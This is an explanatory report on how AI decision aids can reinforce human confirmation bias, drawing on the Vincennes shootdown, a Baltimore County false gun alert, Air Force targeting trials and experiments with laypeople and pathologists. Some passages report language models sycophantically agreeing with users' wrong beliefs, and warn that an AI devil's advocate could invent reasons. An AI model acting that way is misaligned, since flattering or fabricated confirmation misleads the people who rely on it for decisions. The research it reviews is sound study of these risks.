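In baggage screening, the more common danger is that people ignore a correct alarm. Automated detectors mark areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives, but almost no bags contain a bomb. Suppose one bag in a million does, and a detector catches 90 percent of bombs while flagging 10 percent of harmless bags. After an alarm, the chance of a bomb is about nine in a million. Screeners who dismiss an alarm will nearly always be right, so they learn from ordinary work to expect false alarms. Airports partly counteract this by inserting images of fictional threats among those of real bags.

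Screeners and air-defense crews therefore need separate measurements. A screener may expect a bag to be harmless while using a detector set to avoid false alarms, and both will then miss the same bomb. Counting how often screeners follow false alarms would not measure these shared misses.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

One evening in October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a student named Taki Allen at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI security system mistook an empty bag of chips for a possible gun (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). According to the official timeline, the case is more complicated than people simply trusting a wrong machine.

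According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the Omnilert system issued its alert at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police department employee reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon."

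The reviewers correctly canceled the alert within two minutes, but the false alarm still reached the police through the principal. Other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations for information, so an alert could get out without going through the reviewers. By the time police were on their way, an uncertain detection that had already been canceled had become a report of an armed person. Similarly, the label "F-14" on the Vincennes made one operator's conclusion look like a fact.

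WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes video of officers questioning the alert after the student had already faced drawn guns. Doubts raised that late are much less useful than a cancellation that reaches everyone who received the alarm.

School officials initially said that the system was working as intended, but announced retraining about a week later, The Banner reports. Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated. The district said the findings confirmed those of its own review and defended its use of several layers of checking. A study of the reviewers alone would have recorded this case as a success. The case does not show how often people follow such alerts, because alerts cancelled without incident rarely make the news.

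### What have the Air Force's trials measured?

The US Air Force has run some of the few recent experiments that tested AI aids with serving operators. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings battle managers and software companies together for two weeks near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Battle managers direct aircraft and choose which forces should respond to a threat.

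In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, the tools matched weapons to targets that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people and much faster. In an hour, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could check. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and at that rate about 90 of every 300 would be invalid.

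Some of the bad options could easily have looked fine. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options. To catch that mistake, the person would have to think about the weather without a prompt from the tool.

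Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third trial, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one. If those figures held in combat, an operator who rejected the tool's plan and wrote a new one would usually make things worse, so algorithm aversion would be the bigger danger.

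The comparison favored the software, however. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, explained the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background material, but the company with the winning tool had carefully reformatted all of it for its software. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for the human-made plans in general.

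Operators came to trust the tools during the trial. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been skeptical, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Building on an output may be the right way to use a tool that is nearly always close, but an operator who starts from the machine's plan might fix its details without asking whether it addresses the right target. By contrast, The War Zone mentions that in earlier Pentagon tests, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

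DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a larger trial in May 2026 that linked three kinds of tools. One identified and categorized possible objects, another matched them with available forces, and the third generated plans. This trial is closer to air defense than the earlier ones because it includes identification. Linking the tools also lets an error pass from one to the next. If the first tool labels an airliner as a fighter, the others may choose a suitable weapon and a sensible plan for shooting down a fighter. An operator who checks only whether the plan suits the label will miss the error.

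Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager in that trial, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking but could do five or six in that time with the tool, or about one every ten minutes. The team might spend those ten minutes checking the tool's work more carefully, because it no longer has to do everything by hand, or it might approve more plans.

The published results do not show which happened, because they cover speed, the number of options and the quality of the plans, but not how often operators accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later trial that collected data on operators' workload. The Air Force could add the missing measurement with fairly little extra work, since its evaluators already judge whether plans are valid. They would need to ask operators for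 their own assessment, then show them recommendations that include some deliberately bad ones, and count how many of the bad ones they accepted, including those that matched what the operator already thought.

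## What happens when an aid confirms a mistaken first judgment?

When an aid repeats a crew's mistake, it can affect the crew's confidence, whether anyone looks for more evidence, and the final decision. The West Point study recorded cadets' final answers but not their confidence. Other experiments measured both and suggest that agreement makes people more confident even when the adviser is only guessing.

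If a crew has already mistaken an airliner for a fighter, an aid that agrees with them does further harm only if it keeps them from correcting the mistake or leads them to act on it sooner. Suppose a captain will fire once he is 70 percent sure that an aircraft is attacking, and he is now 55 percent sure. If the aid's agreement raises that to 71 percent, he fires, even though the crew's identification of the aircraft hasn't changed.

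### A robot that agreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for less than a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered and rated their confidence again before deciding whether to launch a missile.

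The robot agreed with participants half the time, at random. It warned them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know its answers were random, and they were not told during the 12 rounds whether they had been right. The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, held online, had 423.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
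| Changed their answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Confidence after agreement | +16 points | +16 points |
| Confidence after disagreement, if they kept their answer | −9 points | −8 points |
| Final answers that were correct after disagreement | 54% | 41% |

If we read the ratings as probabilities, agreement raised confidence from about 55 to 71 percent. That increase would be right if the robot judged independently and was correct two times out of three, but it was guessing, so its agreement should not have raised confidence at all. Trusting the robot was an understandable mistake, since participants could hardly have known it was guessing, and in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves.

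These confidence figures combine correct and mistaken first answers. Confidence apparently rose after mistaken answers too. In the researchers' statistical model, people whose first answer was wrong gained about a tenth of a standard deviation more confidence than people whose first answer was right. They may have started out less sure.

People who switched to the robot's answer were about as unsure as before, at 48 points in the first experiment and 54 in the second. They seem to have deferred to the robot without becoming convinced, which is different from scenario fulfillment. The effect also occurred without a humanlike robot. When a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box contradicted people, they still changed their answers 65 percent of the time, so an ordinary console might have a similar effect.

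The experiment had no group that answered twice without a robot, so it can't show whether the robot's agreement stopped people from correcting themselves. Perhaps few would have changed their answers anyway. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military identification, and they recommend repeating the work with military personnel.

### Is the extra confidence a bias?

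Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, found much the same pattern in a medical task. They asked 81 laypeople to read descriptions of symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses. A recorded AI voice then confirmed or contradicted the choice and gave a short reason. Participants changed their diagnosis 1.2 percent of the time after confirmation and 45.7 percent of the time after contradiction. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence rose by 0.96 after confirmation (again 16 percent of the scale's range) and fell by 0.09 after contradiction.

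A perfectly rational person can also show this imbalance, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure of one of two answers and consults an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. If the aid agrees, the person should be 78 percent sure. If it disagrees, the person should switch and be 61 percent sure of the new answer. Confidence rises by 18 points after agreement but by only one point after disagreement.

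The people who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction are a better test. A rational person who is 80 percent confident should rise to 90 percent if the same aid agrees and fall to 63 percent if it disagrees, so disagreement should have the larger effect. In the experiment, these people's confidence fell by only 0.36, much less than confidence rose after agreement. People who kept their answer in the strike simulation showed a similar imbalance. This looks like a tendency to give agreement too much weight, although the people who kept their answers may also have been those who trusted the AI least.

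Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gained confidence from several matching opinions even when those opinions were redundant. Likewise, when an aid uses the same intelligence warning as the crew, its agreement may add very little evidence but can still make the crew much more confident.

Participants also gave their final answer faster when the aid agreed with them, taking 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 seconds when it contradicted them. A quick answer is reasonable when there is no disagreement to resolve, and participants had no further information to check. In an operations room, though, someone could use the extra seconds to read the altitude again.

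### Would experts resist?

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, including 25 pathologists. More than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. The participants looked at 20 images and estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye and often disagree. If they overestimate, a laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumor DNA and get a false negative.

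The participants first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an estimate from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they assessed half the images against a ten-second countdown. The image blurred before time ran out, but they could still answer late.

The researchers looked for "false confirmation," in which an AI's error reinforces a person's own. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent, the pathologist estimates 35 and the AI's estimate is 40. Any compromise will fall between 35 and 40, so the pathologist cannot reach the right answer by adjusting how much to trust the AI.

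To measure confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues selected cases in which the person's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer all erred in the same direction, and the final answer was off by more than five percentage points. For every ten points between the person's first estimate and the AI's, the final answer was about six points away from the AI's (a coefficient of 0.61). Someone who always moved 39 percent of the way toward the AI's estimate would produce the same result, so this alone is not evidence of bias.

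The researchers recognized this problem and added a second test. They took cases in which the first and final estimates were both clearly wrong and calculated how much weight people gave the AI when it was within 15 points of their first estimate and when it was further away.

| | AI close to the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the person's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
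| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The difference between the columns points to confirmation bias, because someone who always gave the AI the same weight would have the same weights in both. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final answer statistically. The researchers also required a shared error in the first column but not in the second. A simpler measure of how far people moved toward the AI differed much less, at 0.55 and 0.49. The confidence scores may partly reflect easier images, since the comparison does not subtract people's confidence when they worked alone.

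### What did time pressure do?

The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry often rely on what they already believe. Instead, the coefficient from the first test fell from 0.65 without a time limit to 0.56 with one, and the researchers concluded that time pressure had weakened the bias.

There is a simpler explanation, since the same drop would occur if people in a hurry moved 44 percent of the way toward the AI's judgment instead of 35 percent, whether or not it agreed with them. The researchers similarly suggest that automation bias may have overshadowed confirmation bias under time pressure.

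*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same experiment to study anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen, and found support for this explanation. Across all 560 estimates made with the AI, participants gave a weight of 0.44 to its figure and 0.55 to their own first estimate. The weight on the AI's figure was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

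These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because nobody made a second estimate without it. A pathologist who looks at an image again may notice an earlier mistake unaided and move closer to the AI's figure. Calling this anchoring may also be too harsh, since it is sensible to give about half the weight to an independent adviser who is about as accurate as you are.

The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 cases (about 7 percent), someone who had been on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold used in genetic testing followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 cases, someone followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. The countdown did not change how often people followed the AI into an error, but their average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points. With only 19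 such cases in each condition, that increase could easily be due to chance.

Like the automation bias rate at West Point, the 7 percent figure leaves out people who were already wrong when the AI agreed with them. Such errors may be more common than the ones it includes. Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

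### What carries over to a crew with minutes to decide?

The pathologists resemble an air-defense crew more than the other participants do, because they were professionals doing a familiar task. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but the group as a whole still gave it considerable weight. The effect of deadlines probably applies to air-defense crews too. In other work that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, people who had 25 seconds instead of 10 disagreed more often with an AI's wrong predictions. A hurried crew may therefore rely more on its aid, which helps if the aid has independent information but not if it shares the crew's bias.

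The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to air defense. A pathologist who sees an AI's estimate two weeks after making one alone may have forgotten that first estimate. An operator who announced "F-14" a minute ago remembers it, and others have already acted on it, so confirmation could affect the operator more strongly.

Tissue images also don't change, whereas an aircraft can climb or turn, and its pilots can answer a radio call. The Vincennes's crew received new data throughout the airliner's seven-minute flight and could have corrected the identification at any point. An experiment with still images cannot show whether new data make a shared mistake easier to correct or give people more to misread.

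Nobody gave the pathologists and the AI the same misleading information. They made the same errors because some images were hard or by chance. An air defense crew and its aid would probably make the same error more often if one intelligence warning had misled both.

### Can an agreeable AI make looking further useless?

A crew can ask a language model for more information, which neither the strike simulation nor the pathology experiment allowed. But the model may choose information that fits the crew's guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study in which people told models from seven families something like "I believe the answer is X." The models agreed with wrong beliefs 64 percent of the time on average.

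Batista and Griffiths argue that such a model can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose the user mentions a guess and the model responds with examples that fit it. If the user assumes the examples are a random sample of the evidence, each one will seem to support the guess. The user becomes more confident, but users as a group are no more likely to be right than before.

The researchers tested this with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two," and the AI offers 8-10-12. With even numbers up to 100, 125,000 sequences fit the real rule and only 48 fit the guess. If the AI had picked a permitted sequence at random, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under the guess as under the real rule. But an AI that picks sequences to match the guess could offer 8-10-12 under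 either rule, so the example is no evidence for the guess.

The 557 participants, recruited online, saw 2-4-6 and two more sequences from a chatbot. After each sequence, they stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
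| Freely, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% | Not reported separately |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm guesses. Its sequences could all be valid and still mislead people because they left out the cases that would have exposed the mistake. An aid that answered a question about an F-14 with accurate facts about F-14s could mislead a crew in the same way.

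The experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot was much less useful than a random sample of evidence. It does not show that people would have done better without a chatbot, because everyone used one. More people in the random group also quit before giving a final confidence rating, 16 percent compared with 2 percent in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

Language models can make the same mistake when they investigate on their own. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models played 1,200 rule-discovery games and chose their own tests. The more a model favored tests that fitted its current guess, the less likely it was to find the rule. An aid that starts with the same wrong identification as the crew might therefore fail to look for evidence against it, even if nobody has told it what the crew thinks.

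Checking outside sources does not always correct the mistake. As noted earlier, people became surer of an AI's wrong answers after researching them online. Recchia and colleagues also had the AI guide some participants' research, but those participants gained no overall advantage.

People may also look less carefully if finding a mistake creates more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong figures. The AI's answer came first, so the study does not test what happens when an AI confirms a person's own guess. But an operator who doubts an established label also faces extra work, because changing it means explaining the correction to everyone who has used the label.

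### Why did a larger experiment find less to worry about?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a somewhat sycophantic AI moved people away from their first inclination. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or updating a probability. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot.

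Most of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised (62 percent) supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. People also made somewhat smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen.

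A more sycophantic version of the chatbot removed the benefit. It raised supporting considerations 77 percent of the time, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as without a chatbot. So sycophancy pushed people toward their first inclination, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed that effect.

The two studies can be reconciled, because an adviser can be worse than a fair sample of the evidence but still better than no adviser. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with random evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no chatbot.

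The chatbots also provided different kinds of information. In the number game, the chatbot mainly supplied sequences, and a sequence chosen to fit a wrong guess could not correct it. In the decision tasks, 38 percent of the considerations favored the other side, and some may have been new to the user. One good objection may be enough to change someone's mind, even if it comes with several compliments. The chatbot could also explain a calculation.

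For a crew, the effect depends largely on what data the aid has. If a language model has the radar track, its reply might include the fact that the supposed fighter is climbing, even if most of the reply supports the crew. A model that only retrieves documents about F-14s is closer to the number game. A crew may also have less time for an objection to come up. Conversations in the decision experiment lasted about three minutes, almost half of Flight 655's time in the air.

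Conlon and Schwardmann write that their evidence "should assuage such worries" about AI as a source of confirmation. It does ease the fear that ordinary chatbots generally push people to extremes. It is less reassuring about shared mistakes, because the averages combine people whose chatbot supported a wrong first inclination with everyone else. The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors by less. A crew could therefore find such an aid helpful and feel surer without becoming much more accurate.

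### Has anyone tested a trained crew and its aid together?

No published experiment appears to have given a trained military crew and its decision aid the same false expectation. Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But their cadets worked alone, and the AI's errors were random.

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describes a larger study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments. Unlike the civilians in the strike simulation, who usually gave way to a robot, these participants showed strong aversion to algorithms, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. But people who readily reject an aid that contradicts them may still welcome one that agrees,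 so aversion would not necessarily protect a crew from a shared mistake.

Agreement does not always make people trust an aid either. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants had either a robot or a human adviser. Some of those with the robot refused to give it credit even when its advice matched their own view. One called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. However, someone who doubts a machine's moral advice might still trust it to identify an aircraft.

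The earlier experiments tested trained Army analysts and Patriot officers, some of them in pairs, but did not give them an AI aid biased toward the same answer.

Researchers could test this directly by putting crews in a simulator and sending a false warning to the crew, the aid, both or neither. Comparing the four groups would show whether a shared warning does more harm than two separate ones. The researchers would need to record each crew's first identification, their confidence, which data they checked and whether they fired. They would also need to compare what operators said with what their displays showed, because otherwise they could not distinguish scenario fulfillment from ordinary trust in the aid.

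## Which displays, procedures and training make a crew look again?

After the loss of Flight 655, Admiral Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the transponder panel's gate follow the selected aircraft, and to consider showing altitude on the large screens that the captain watched, according to the Department of Defense report. He also wanted crews to practice among real or simulated airliners.

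A moving gate would have kept the stray military reply off the panel, so nobody could have misread it. This change takes the crew no time and works whatever they expect to see.

Showing altitude on the large screen would help only if someone looked at it. The senior air-warfare officer never read the altitude on his own console, but Captain Rogers was already watching the large screen, and he or someone else might have noticed the number rising. Admiral Crowe suggested displaying "ascending" or "descending" as well, so that nobody would have to remember an earlier altitude to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

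Crowe also proposed changing procedure so that the senior air-warfare officer or the anti-air warfare coordinator would confirm important reports, particularly those that arrive "just as the Captain is approaching the firing point." There was time for this on the Vincennes, where the first report of a descent came at least 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. An aircraft flying at 380 knots gets about half a nautical mile closer in the five seconds it might take to read an altitude from a console.

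Having a second person read the data instead of repeating what the first person said is probably the simplest protection against scenario fulfillment proposed after the shootdown. The second person should read out the number, because an officer who also expects an F-14 and hears "confirm it's attacking" may look for signs of an attack.

For training, Fogarty suggested that some of the drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. A crew that fired at everything inbound would then sometimes fail the exercise. He also wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, since air defense crews would probably not see them as a threat at that height. Airlines would use more time and fuel, but the air defense crews would not have to do anything differently.

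### What did the Navy's stress program build?

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the Navy's research program on stress, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The program's best-known product was an experimental display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display and reports tests of it.

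The researchers first studied how officers worked without it. When officers assessed a situation, about 87 percent of their exchanges involved matching it to something they had seen before, and 12 percent involved building a story to explain it. In simulated scenarios, experienced officers mixed up track numbers and confused climbing aircraft with descending ones. Some kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario, regardless of new information. The false descent reported on the Vincennes therefore resembles errors that experienced officers made in simulation, and overloaded memory may be part of the explanation.

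The designers decided that the display should not filter the data or make the decision. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows what the system knows about the situation. The designers mostly built status displays. Officers who had tried earlier versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

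One panel plotted an aircraft's past altitude and distance from the ship, so that a climb appeared as a rising line. Another, called the basis for assessment, was meant to counter confirmation bias. For each possible assessment of an aircraft, it listed the evidence for and against it and the assumptions an officer had to accept. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft carried a weapon to call it a threat, and could then ask a friendly pilot to look.

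For Flight 655 at 10:22, a panel of this kind might have shown something like this:

| | Attacking F-14 | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | One Mode II reply, no answer to warnings, course toward the ship | Steady climb, Mode III replies, position inside an air corridor |
| Evidence against | Steady climb, no fighter radar detected | One Mode II reply, no answer to warnings |
| Assumptions | The Mode II reply came from this aircraft, and its radar is off | The flight left late, and its pilots are not listening to the distress frequency |

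The row listing assumptions may be the most useful. Nobody on the Vincennes seems to have asked whether the Mode II reply came from a different aircraft, and the panel would have shown that the crew was assuming it came from the one they were tracking. But the panel can list an assumption only if its designers have thought of it.

### Did the display reduce errors?

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information center. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

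Teams using the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They warned aircraft and illuminated them with radar about as often as they did without the display. Officers were looking at the display in 66 percent of the observations and rated its usefulness at nearly 6 out of 7.

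These are good results, but they mostly concern the danger of missing an attacker. The paper doesn't report how many harmless aircraft teams misidentified or engaged, or how many seconds decisions took. Officers thought the basis for assessment would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

The researchers also could not test the panels separately, so the improvement could have come entirely from clearer graphics, with no reduction in confirmation bias. Officers mostly used the top half of the display, which summarized an aircraft's data, history and the actions due against it. They said the evidence panel, in the bottom half, helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time, which suggests that it may help least when an aircraft is minutes away.

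Teams with the display also exchanged less sensor data aloud and asked fewer questions about speed and altitude. This saved time, but it could make errors harder to catch, because nobody else hears the number when an officer silently misreads an altitude.

In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith later described plans to test the display and the program's training together. This was sensible because a crew that has never practiced with an evidence panel may not think to open it in a crisis.

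### Can a list of actions influence a crew without changing its beliefs?

The display also had a response manager, which listed planned actions and showed the distances at which each would be useful. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, St. John (1998) tested whether the contents of such a list affected officers' orders. Sixteen Navy officers looked at snapshots of eight aircraft for up to 15 seconds each. They saw either a full list of actions, a short list chosen for that type of aircraft, or the full list with the more suitable actions marked in color. The officers were told that the actions were only suggestions.

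For aircraft labeled "assumed commercial," officers gave milder orders when they saw the short list, which contained only defensive and monitoring actions. The lists influenced the eight more experienced officers as much as the other officers, but did not change how threatening the officers thought the aircraft were. St. John concluded that the list worked as a memory aid and directed attention to certain actions.

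So a crew can identify an aircraft correctly and still choose from a list of actions based on the aid's misclassification. If an aid misclassified an attacker as an airliner, a short list might leave out the actions that would save the ship. Officers gave similar orders with the color-coded full list and the plain full list, so showing all the options may be a simple safeguard. The evidence is mixed for the opposite error, misclassifying an airliner as an attacker. The short list made no significant difference for "assumed enemy" aircraft in this experiment, but it had in an earlier one.

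### Does laying out the evidence correct a wrong belief?

Intelligence agencies have a manual version of the evidence panel called analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, marks how well each item fits each hypothesis, and looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This should help someone who has been collecting support for a favorite explanation.

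The technique has had disappointing results. In Cheikes and colleagues' study of the USS Iowa explosion, it reduced confirmation bias only among participants without experience as analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts who had just learned the technique were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not. The researchers reduced the average error by 61 percent with a statistical method, which adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 1 and then averaged them across analysts.

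A table of evidence doesn't show how much each item should count, so someone who expects an F-14 can put the climb in the "against" column and still dismiss it. A crew also has no time to fill in a table, so the aid has to do it, and the aid may leave out the same things the crew would. Averaging people's judgments avoids the weighting problem, but it works well only if those people make different mistakes.

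Displaying uncertainty has a little more support. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when their display made clear how uncertain the enemy's location was. An air-defense display could similarly show "fighter or airliner" as long as the measurements fit both.

### Should the crew answer before seeing the aid's answer?

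If an operator has to enter an identification before the aid displays its own, the operator can't copy the aid's mistake, and any disagreement becomes visible. The operator could press one of three buttons, "fighter," "airliner" or "unsure," which would take a few seconds.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice, with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not lengthen the task. The main drawback was a stronger attachment to the first answer, which is serious if that answer is wrong.

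Answering first also doesn't prevent an error that comes from an intelligence warning given to both the operator and the aid. They will independently give the same wrong answer, and the operator may find the match even more convincing because neither copied the other. A rule that calls for a second look whenever the crew and the aid disagree would never catch a shared mistake either.

A better trigger would be a conflict between what operators say and what the track data show. Speech recognition could monitor the voice circuits and flag a report of "descending" about an aircraft that is climbing. This would catch scenario fulfillment even if everyone in the room believed the aircraft was a fighter and the aid's own classifier had labeled it as one. The system would have to identify which track the speaker meant, which is difficult when crews shorten their reports, and operators would learn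 to ignore it if false alerts were frequent. There appears to be no published test of such a system on an air-defense crew.

### Would a devil's advocate help?

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. An officer on the Vincennes briefly did this unasked by calling out "possible COMAIR," but the crew had no rule requiring anyone to answer such an objection, for instance by saying what evidence ruled out an airliner.

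Assigning an officer in advance to play devil's advocate guarantees an objection, but it also makes the objection easy to dismiss. If he must object to every identification, he will do so whether the crew is right or wrong, so only the content of his objection can be evidence of an error. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that genuine dissenters led groups to more and better solutions than people playing devil's advocate did.

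Software can challenge a crew's judgment without a junior member having to contradict a superior. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups of people a language model that argued against either another AI's recommendation or the group's majority. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, without much extra work. But the groups were not identifying aircraft under fire, and a crew might not have time to read a paragraph of counterarguments.

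An AI devil's advocate could also invent reasons. A language model told to argue that an aircraft is an airliner will do so even when the aircraft is attacking. An operator can check a recorded measurement at a glance, so it would be safer to limit the model to reporting one that conflicts with the current label, such as "climbing 2,000 feet a minute," or reporting that there is none.

### What if the aid does not know what the crew thinks?

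Designers could withhold the crew's labels, messages and intelligence warnings from an aid, so that it judges the aircraft only by its own measurements. This also keeps the crew from counting a warning twice, once directly and once through the aid's output. The nearest evidence comes from a study of people. In 2006 Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had earlier judged to match, but said the pair came from a notorious misidentification. Three experts now said the prints did not match, and a fourth could not decide. Five people are too few to estimate how common the effect is, but the result shows why some forensic laboratories keep background information from their examiners.

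Withholding a warning from the aid makes the aid's own assessments less accurate when the warning is true. The crew can make up for this by combining the aid's evidence with the warning, but that is hard to do in a hurry. One compromise is to run the aid twice, with and without the warning, and show both results.

Suppose a warning puts the odds of an attack at 9:1, and the radar data are three times as likely if the aircraft is an airliner as if it is an attacker. An aid that uses both the warning and the radar data gives odds of 3:1, or a 75 percent chance of an attack. An aid that starts from even odds and uses only the radar data gives 25 percent. A crew that sees only the 75 percent might think the radar had confirmed the warning. A crew that sees both numbers would know that the aircraft's own behavior made an attack less likely.

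Running a classifier a second time should take a fraction of a second, but crews would need training to understand the difference between the two results. The second run also fails as a check if the aid has already learned the same expectation, for example from training tracks that past crews mislabeled. An officer using a language model has to leave the guess out of the question, asking "What could this aircraft be?" rather than whether it is an F-14.

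### Showing where a label came from

The large screen on the Vincennes displayed "F-14" but not the basis for that label. A label such as "F-14, entered by operator, one Mode II reply, not repeated" would have shown Rogers that the system had not measured the aircraft's type. Anyone who doubted the reply could also have traced what depended on it. For targets on land, the most useful detail may be the date someone last checked the record.

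A later version of the Navy's display showed current readings in a bright color and older ones in gray, and gave the age of each alert instead of its arrival time, because officers wanted to know how old the information was. Adding the source to each label would take a second or two to read, but doing so for dozens of tracks would clutter the screen. The system could show the source only for the selected aircraft, or only when a label is based on a single report.

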